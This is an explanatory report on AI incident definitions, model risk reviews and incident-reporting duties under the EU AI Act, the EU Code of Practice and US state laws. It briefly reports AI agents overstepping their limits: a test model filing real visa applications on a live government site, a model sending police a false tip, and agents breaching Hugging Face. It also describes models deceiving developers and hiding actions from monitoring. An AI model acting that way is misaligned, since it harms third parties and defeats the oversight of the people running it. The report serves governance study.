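# Reporting AI incidents to regulators and using incident logs in model risk reviews

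## AI incidents, incident reports and model risk reviews

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 such events since 2016 from public databases, including one in November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The company that made the system, or the organisation using it, must report some incidents to a public authority within days or even hours. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring this for AI, and older reporting duties exist in fields such as medical devices, aviation and data breaches.

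An incident is also evidence about the system. Whoever approved the system relied on assumptions, for instance about how often it would err and whom the errors would affect, and the organisation's incident records may contradict them. In a model risk review, a practice that comes from banking, the organisation reopens the approval in light of such evidence.

A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses such a system or model in its work. For example, a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the firm that develops and sells the tool is the provider.

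### What counts as an incident

McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* how the AI Incident Database, a public collection that began as a spreadsheet in 2018, chose the word "incident" by eliminating the alternatives. "Accidents" and "malfunctions" left out intentional harms, "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" did not describe events, and "crashes" was too specific.

People who use the term "AI incident" disagree about its meaning, mainly about whether harm must actually have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many others borrow, requires actual harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds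 of harm. These are harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" where such harm is plausible but has not occurred.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead define a hazard as a condition of the system, such as a latent flaw, and an incident as something that happens, whether or not it causes harm. Their usage is more practical for record-keeping, since a flaw that has never been triggered and a flaw that almost hurt someone need different entries.

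Several other definitions also include near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions used by the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, and found that both accept events with only potential harm. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a standard for the contents of incident reports, due in October 2027. Its working definition, as presented in Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, covers events that can result in harm and expressly includes near misses. The draft does not specify who must report, when, or to whom.

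In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA added a definition that does not depend on harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, takes significant steps nobody told it to take and thereby breaches the limits its operator set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example. The AI company Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Under the OECD definition this is probably only a hazard, but it closely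 fits the agencies' description of a control incident.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Status of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Yes | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database (Sidhu and colleagues) | No, and an allegation is enough | Incident |
| AIAAIC Repository (Sidhu and colleagues) | No, but the event must be public | Incident, if harm was possible |
| ISO/IEC working draft (Garris) | No | Incident |
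| US "control incident" (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No, a significant breach of the operator's controls is enough | Separate category, "control near-miss" |

Most statutes are narrower, because their duties apply to particular categories of event, such as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act or a "critical safety incident" under California's law.

It can also be hard to tell where one incident stops and the next begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A lending model that wrongly turns down a thousand applicants could count as one incident or a thousand. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in treating a continuing episode, including later lawsuits, as a single incident. This is a sensible convention for a database, but it leaves out the number of people affected unless somebody records that separately.

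Officials have not settled these questions either. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, were still proposing basic categories that separated attacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. NIST's bulletin on the workshop's findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published that November, listed how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

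### The report, the log and the public database

"Report" is as slippery a word as "incident", because people use it for documents with different owners and different readers.

In the legal sense, an incident report is a formal notice to a public authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes it as one-way and reactive, with a company notifying the authority when a specific event meets defined criteria. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes this from the continuing exchange of safety information among companies and from incident response, the work of containing the damage. Outsiders may never see the report. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, serious-incident reports go to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that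 enforce product rules, with no parallel duty to inform the public.

An incident log is an organisation's internal record of its incidents and near misses, whether or not they must be reported. The organisation decides who reads it, although a regulator or a court may be able to demand a copy. Engineers also use "log" for the automatic record of what a system received, produced and did. Investigators use these technical logs as evidence and record their findings in the incident log. A well-kept incident log includes small failures that need not be reported to any authority, so it is usually the best place to look for a pattern in one model's failures.

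Public databases draw mainly on press coverage. By May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 6,173 "incident reports". Each is a published account that anyone may submit and human editors review, and several may describe the same incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated, using language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that this filter also lets through composite stories and accounts of mere vulnerabilities. The collections also overlap. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker consists of AI Incident Database records with new labels, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

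CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this citizen reporting, as opposed to mandatory and voluntary reporting, which usually go to a government agency. Companies contribute little to the public record. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with US securities filings from before and after the event. A failure that no journalist, victim or watchdog notices can therefore be recorded in a company's log, and perhaps in a regulator's files, but be missing from the databases that researchers use.

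### Model risk and its origin in banking

Banks relied on computer models for important decisions well before today's AI. In *Model Validation* (2000), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, noted that these banks routinely used models to score credit and measure trading risk. It had seen several banks suffer because managers trusted a wrong estimate or read too much into a correct one. In many more cases, misuse of a model could have led to large losses, which banks "avoided only fortuitously". The OCC was already treating these near misses as a reason for tighter control.

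Model risk is the possibility of harm or loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers both causes, as does the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced it. For example, a scoring model might have an error in its code, or it might be sound but built on data from salaried borrowers and then applied to the self-employed. Checking the code won't reveal the second problem.

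Validation is independent testing of whether a model works as intended and where it fails, done as far as possible by people who did not build it. The OCC described three methods in 2000: reviewing the model's logic, comparing its results with those of other models, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. Models bought from vendors also need validation. Banks that validated such products often found material processing errors, although some banks had believed that commercial products were already proven by their use in the market.

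A model inventory lists an organisation's models, with the owner, use, risk rating and validation status of each. If a bank discovers a fault in one vendor's software, it can use the inventory to find which of its other models depend on the same software. Without an inventory, staff have to ask around to find out.

A model risk review is a reassessment of whether a model may stay in use and on what conditions. It takes place on a fixed schedule or after a trigger such as an incident. The reviewers may confirm the approval, restrict the model to certain decisions, demand repairs or withdraw it. They need the incident log as well as the original test results, since validation before launch can only cover the situations that the testers thought of. They also need enough authority in the organisation to get unwelcome findings acted on.

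### Learning and accountability

Incident reporting serves two purposes, learning from failures so that they do not recur and holding someone responsible for the harm. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and conclude that systems rarely serve both purposes in practice, because the two tend to require opposite designs.

Learning from incidents depends on people reporting many of them and reporting them candidly. Serious harm is uncommon, so most of the available lessons come from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. The person who knows about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake, and has little reason to report it if the consequence is a fine or dismissal. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites precedents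 in other fields, including the Basel II banking framework, under which near-miss data feed into risk management, and international aviation rules that require no-blame investigation of near misses.

Wei and Heim's leading example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

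Accountability requires nearly the opposite, with a legal duty to report, a named reporter, and a recipient that can investigate and punish. Such systems usually focus on severe harm, and they can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research in which mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to US state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful.

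The aviation reporting system may not work well in other industries. When the US railway regulator copied it, also with NASA as administrator, only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, given how closely they compete and how little they already disclose about their models. They suggest building separate, single-purpose systems. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wants near misses reported mainly through voluntary channels, and warns that broad mandates would discourage sharing. The argument has support from aviation, though it also suits the companies that would otherwise have to report.

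Separate channels help less with the incident log, because an organisation cannot easily keep one candid record for its engineers and another for its lawyers. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Staff who expect their entries to appear in court will write less in them.

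### The path of an incident

A hypothetical European bank uses a credit-scoring system bought from an outside provider. In January 2028, a faulty update makes the system reject applicants of one nationality. The update also shows some applicants' files to other applicants.

The first step is detection, which may come late and from outside the bank. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so the bank could well first learn of the problem from a rejected applicant's complaint. The bank and the provider must then each decide whether the event crosses a reporting threshold, the legal test for a duty to report. The rejections and the exposed files may fall under different laws and concern different authorities.

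If the event crosses a threshold, the organisation must report it within a set time. The law counts that time from a defined moment, such as when the organisation becomes aware of the event, which can be long after the event itself. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline that starts at detection would not have covered it.

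The bank often has to report the incident before anyone knows the cause, so some laws allow staged reporting, with a short first notice and fuller accounts later. Meanwhile, investigators preserve evidence and establish what the update changed and whom it affected. They record their findings in the incident log, beside any earlier near misses with the same system. In the model risk review, the bank uses the log to decide whether the scoring system may stay in use and under what limits. The last step is a change of policy. The bank might stop accepting vendor updates that it has not tested, and a supervisor that receives similar reports from several banks might require all of them to do the same.

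## Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the most capable class of model, to report them to the European Commission's AI Office. By December 2026, only the Article 55 duty had practical effect, because an amendment of July 2026 had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 cannot apply to any system until those rules start.

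An AI system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of these laws and needs a third-party safety assessment. The hypothetical bank's credit-scoring system would fall under Annex III, and a hospital's diagnostic tool would usually fall under Annex I.

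### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
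- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition covers only harm that has happened, so it excludes near misses. Its wording is close to the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident", though the OECD also includes serious harm to communities and expressly names labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD counts violations of rights only if they are serious, a condition the Act does not set.

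The Act does not explain most of these terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the confusion this causes for companies trying to set up reporting procedures. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025). There was still no final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and none appears to have followed by early December.

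The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the best available indication of how the Commission interprets the reporting duty, though it is not binding and several of its lists still end in a placeholder. Its description of serious harm to health draws on EU guidance on medical devices and includes a hospital stay, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, surgery to prevent such impairment, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant activities of daily life.

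The infrastructure harm covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or the supply of basic goods. It is irreversible if operators have to rebuild physical structures, if they cannot restore essential records such as patient data, or if replacing something like a power substation would take years. On this reading, a city-wide blackout that engineers repair overnight would not count as infrastructure harm, although a death during the blackout could make the incident reportable.

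Under the draft, property damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose and should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. The 5% threshold is so low that almost any damage meeting the first condition would also exceed it. For the environment, the Commission refers to existing directives and looks at how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

The draft is most open to challenge on fundamental rights. The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, so an infringement should be reportable only if it interferes significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of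 different ethnic backgrounds. The limit is meant to spare authorities many reports that need no action. But Article 3(49) contains no requirement of scale, and a court could decide that one person's unlawful rejection is enough, so a provider that relies on the draft and does not report an infringement is taking a risk.

### Direct and indirect causes

Under the European Commission's draft, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. Indirect causes count too, even when a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm. This matters because most high-risk systems advise people who then decide. In one of the draft's examples, a physician relies on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical image, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a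 scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable.

The draft limits this to cases where the deployer used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident did not stem from unexpected user errors. These conditions are difficult to apply together. For example, a tired doctor who accepts a wrong result without checking it has made an error, but providers can easily foresee it. The provider first decides whether the error was foreseeable or unexpected, and has an interest in calling it unexpected.

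Under the draft, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. If a provider documents 95% accuracy and accuracy in use drops to 85%, the drop is a malfunction. It becomes a serious incident if it leads to one of the four harms. Detailed performance claims thus make it easier to establish later that a system malfunctioned.

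### Deadlines and the first report

The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text that incorporates the July 2026 amendments, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must also report within a set number of days of becoming aware of the incident, so it cannot gain time by investigating the cause slowly. The limit is 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". For a death, suspicion of a link is enough to require a report.

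A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across borders. In one form, the breach harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the responsible company is based. In the other, the same operator commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. Under the European Commission's draft, the event must also be a serious incident.

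In the bank example, suppose Article 73 covers the scoring system and its provider learns of the rejections on 10 January 2028. The provider has until 25 January to report. If banks in three countries installed the same faulty update, the event may be a widespread infringement, in which case the deadline becomes 12 January. The provider may not know on the first day how many of its customers have the fault, so working to the shorter deadline until it has checked would be prudent.

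It is not entirely clear whose awareness counts, because the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The mention of the deployer probably refers to cases in which the deployer must report in the provider's place. If a deployer's knowledge also started the provider's deadline, a provider could miss a two-day deadline before learning of the incident. The draft guidance does not address this.

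Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and complete it later, and the Act sets no date for the complete version. Under the Commission's draft, if it is still unclear after two days whether an infrastructure disruption is irreversible, the provider should send an initial report anyway.

The Commission published a reporting template for high-risk systems alongside the guidance, and both are still drafts. According to DLA Piper, the template is meant to ensure that providers record the minimum necessary information and pass it to the authorities.

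### Investigation and the authorities' response

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and the European Commission's draft would require it to respond to them within 24 hours.

Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft interprets alteration broadly. It includes software updates, configuration changes and hardware replacements that affect components involved in the incident, as well as overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files.

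Undoing the faulty update would change the software component at fault, but the system will keep rejecting applicants until the bank's provider does this. The Act requires the provider to inform the authorities of the change but not to wait for their permission, so it should be enough to send a short message and then make the repair immediately. The provider should also keep a copy of the faulty version for the investigators.

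Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know the location, the draft sends the report to the authority where the deployer has its place of business. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures under the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement. These include withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. If the first report was incomplete, the seven days may end before anyone knows the cause. For an infringement of fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

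Much of this national system was not in place in mid-2026. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. Nearly a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a final contact point, and that three more notifications were awaiting adoption of the national decision.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems that financial institutions provide. When the AI Office supervises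 a high-risk system, the provider must report serious incidents to it instead of to the national authorities, and the AI Office passes the information to the provider's home authority. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, but a separate company selling a similar tool based on OpenAI's model would report to the national authorities.

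### The deployer's part

Deployers will often notice an incident first, because they work with the system every day. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in its draft.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. If a provider overlooks an email sent on Friday evening, the bank could by Saturday night be responsible for filing a formal report and investigating a system whose code it may never have seen. The bank can reduce this risk by using its contract to require the provider to have someone available at all hours.

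### Where other EU laws already require a report

Article 73 avoids some duplicate reporting by narrowing the duty. If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting rules under other EU law, then under the AI Act it has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. The European Commission's draft counts the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance as equivalent. The bank example would probably still be reportable, since systematic rejection of one nationality is the kind of infringement the draft describes.

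The draft is inconsistent on critical infrastructure. In one passage, the Commission says that a severe disruption reported by a provider under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive is also a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. In a later passage, it says that the AI Act duty for AI systems in this sector covers only violations of fundamental rights, because NIS2 and a related directive already require reports. If the later passage is right, the two-day deadline for infrastructure would cover very few incidents. The exemption in Article 73 is narrower. It depends on whether the provider itself is subject to an equivalent duty, and a company that sells control software to an electricity grid may not be.

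Article 73 does not apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. The European Union's 2026 regulation moved machinery into this group. It also requires the Commission to add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, so a comparable reporting duty should eventually apply to AI in machinery.

### When Article 73 takes effect

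Published accounts differ on whether the 2026 postponement covers incident reporting. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. When the EU institutions reached their provisional agreement, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules facing delay. Another commentary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone.

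On its face, the amending regulation postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 73 has no effect for now. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply. Those rules are part of Section 1, which has been postponed.

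Article 111(2), which the European Union reworded in the same regulation, also means that Article 73 cannot yet bind providers of systems now on the market. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly from then on. The main exception is the ban on certain AI practices, which applies either way.

The regulation's treatment of machinery also suggests that legislators expected incident reporting to begin with the other high-risk rules. According to the preamble, the machinery requirements, including those modelled on Article 73, should apply by 2 August 2028 to align with the start of the high-risk regime. Article 73 is therefore best read as being in force but creating no duty before 2 December 2027. The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) is clearer because it is in Section 3, which the postponement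 covers directly.

Article 111(2) could exempt some systems from reporting long after 2027. According to the preamble, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design does not change. A recruitment system that went on sale in 2026 and never changed significantly might never come under Article 73. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In the bank example, the provider would have to report only if it first marketed the scoring system on or after 2 December 2027, or if the design changed significantly after that date. Whether a faulty update counts as such a change is debatable.

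### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Article 55 reporting duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

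Article 55 sets no deadline in days. It also relies on a definition in Article 3(49) that does not quite fit, because the definition covers incidents involving AI systems, while Article 55 covers the models that companies use to build them. The European Commission acknowledges this in its draft guidelines for high-risk systems and refers model providers to separate guidelines and a voluntary code.

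That code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) replaces "without undue delay" with a timetable for reporting serious incidents. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

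| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
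| Later reports | Complete report, no date set | Update every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |

The Code's five-day category, which includes the theft of a model's weights, has no counterpart among the four harms in Article 3(49). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The Code thus requires a report of the theft even if no one has yet used the stolen copy to do harm.

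The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends that the authorities take. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. They must also describe any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Companies therefore need to record near misses before a serious incident occurs, although a near miss alone does not require a report.

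According to act legal, the company has to report only what it knows, but must note what is missing. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, and it must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Commission published the final template for models on 4 November 2025, while the one for high-risk systems is still a draft. Act legal points out that the template for models has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, even though reports are filed in stages. The Commission states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal questions whether this will hold in practice.

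Signatories also commit to monitoring press reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and to giving users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that has made this commitment will find it hard to claim it didn't know about a failure covered in the press.

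### Who has signed the Code and what it binds them to

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting timetable. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign.

Signing the Code does not make its timetable legally binding. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the drafters, reproduces the Code's statement that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation goes further, describing such codes as having limited legal effect and creating no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on this Code to demonstrate compliance because the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

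A signatory that reports a cybersecurity breach on the eighth day has broken its commitment to report within five days, but has not automatically broken the Act. The Commission would have to find that eight days was an undue delay, and the company's commitment would weaken its defence. Meta has the same legal duty but has not committed to the five-day deadline. Companies that do not sign may show compliance by other appropriate means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they have less certainty about how quickly they must report.

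### Fines and the start of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so for the first year companies had a duty to report but could not be fined for failing to do so.

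Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may now fine a provider of a general-purpose model for intentional or negligent infringements. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the provider before deciding, and must take into account commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the amount, which gives signatories a further reason to honour the timetable.

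For high-risk systems, the penalty for a late or missing report depends on each member state's law. Article 99 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of listed provisions. The list includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Article 73. A provider without proper reporting procedures could still face such a fine, because those procedures are part of the quality management that the Act requires.

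For the systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the European Union's 2026 regulation allows it to impose fines up to the same ceiling for breaches of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 does not list. Once Article 73 takes practical effect, a provider that reports late to the AI Office could therefore be fined up to 3% of its turnover, while the maximum fine for the same delay in reporting to a national authority may vary by country.

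## Reporting duties on AI developers in the United States and other countries

No US federal statute requires AI developers in general to report incidents. Three states have passed reporting laws for the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require reports of a "critical safety incident", a category that is in most respects much narrower than the EU's "serious incident".

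The reporting duty applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

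A count of computing operations is a rough guide to what a model can do. An efficiently trained model could be highly capable and still fall below the threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers of models below the threshold to report incidents but do not require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

None of the three laws requires deployers to report. The hypothetical bank would have no duty under them, and neither would the provider of its credit-scoring system unless that company also trained frontier models.

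### What counts as a critical safety incident

The shared definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. This category requires actual harm.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. This category requires actual harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. This category requires actual harm.
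4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This category requires no harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

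Some summaries give different figures for New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) puts the state's threshold at 100 people, which appears to predate its 2026 amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the amended definition as virtually identical to the other two.

The amount of harm that makes an incident reportable varies widely between categories. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights if one person is hurt as a result. If nobody is hurt, none of the three states requires a report, although a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the theft to the EU. An AI agent could delete a company's records and cause $20 million in losses without meeting the definition, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

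Early warning therefore depends almost entirely on the deception category, which is the hardest to apply. The developer has to decide whether its own model used "deceptive techniques" or merely made an error, and whether the behaviour materially increased a catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials concluded that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold.

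California's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition. Its first category also includes damage to property, and all four categories cover any foundation model, whatever its training compute. The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

### The three state laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
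|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Where the report goes | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
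| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Required contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description; the state's reporting channel also covers internal use |
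| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public disclosure | Exempt from freedom of information law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how many days it lasts. In California, a developer that is still investigating could argue that it has seen only unusual behaviour and has not yet discovered a critical safety incident. That argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

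Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, engineers find records clearly showing that a model hid its actions from their monitoring system, and that the event fits the fourth category. Reports are due in New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March, and in California by 16 March. A company covered by all three laws has little reason to plan around California's later deadline, because it will already have written the report.

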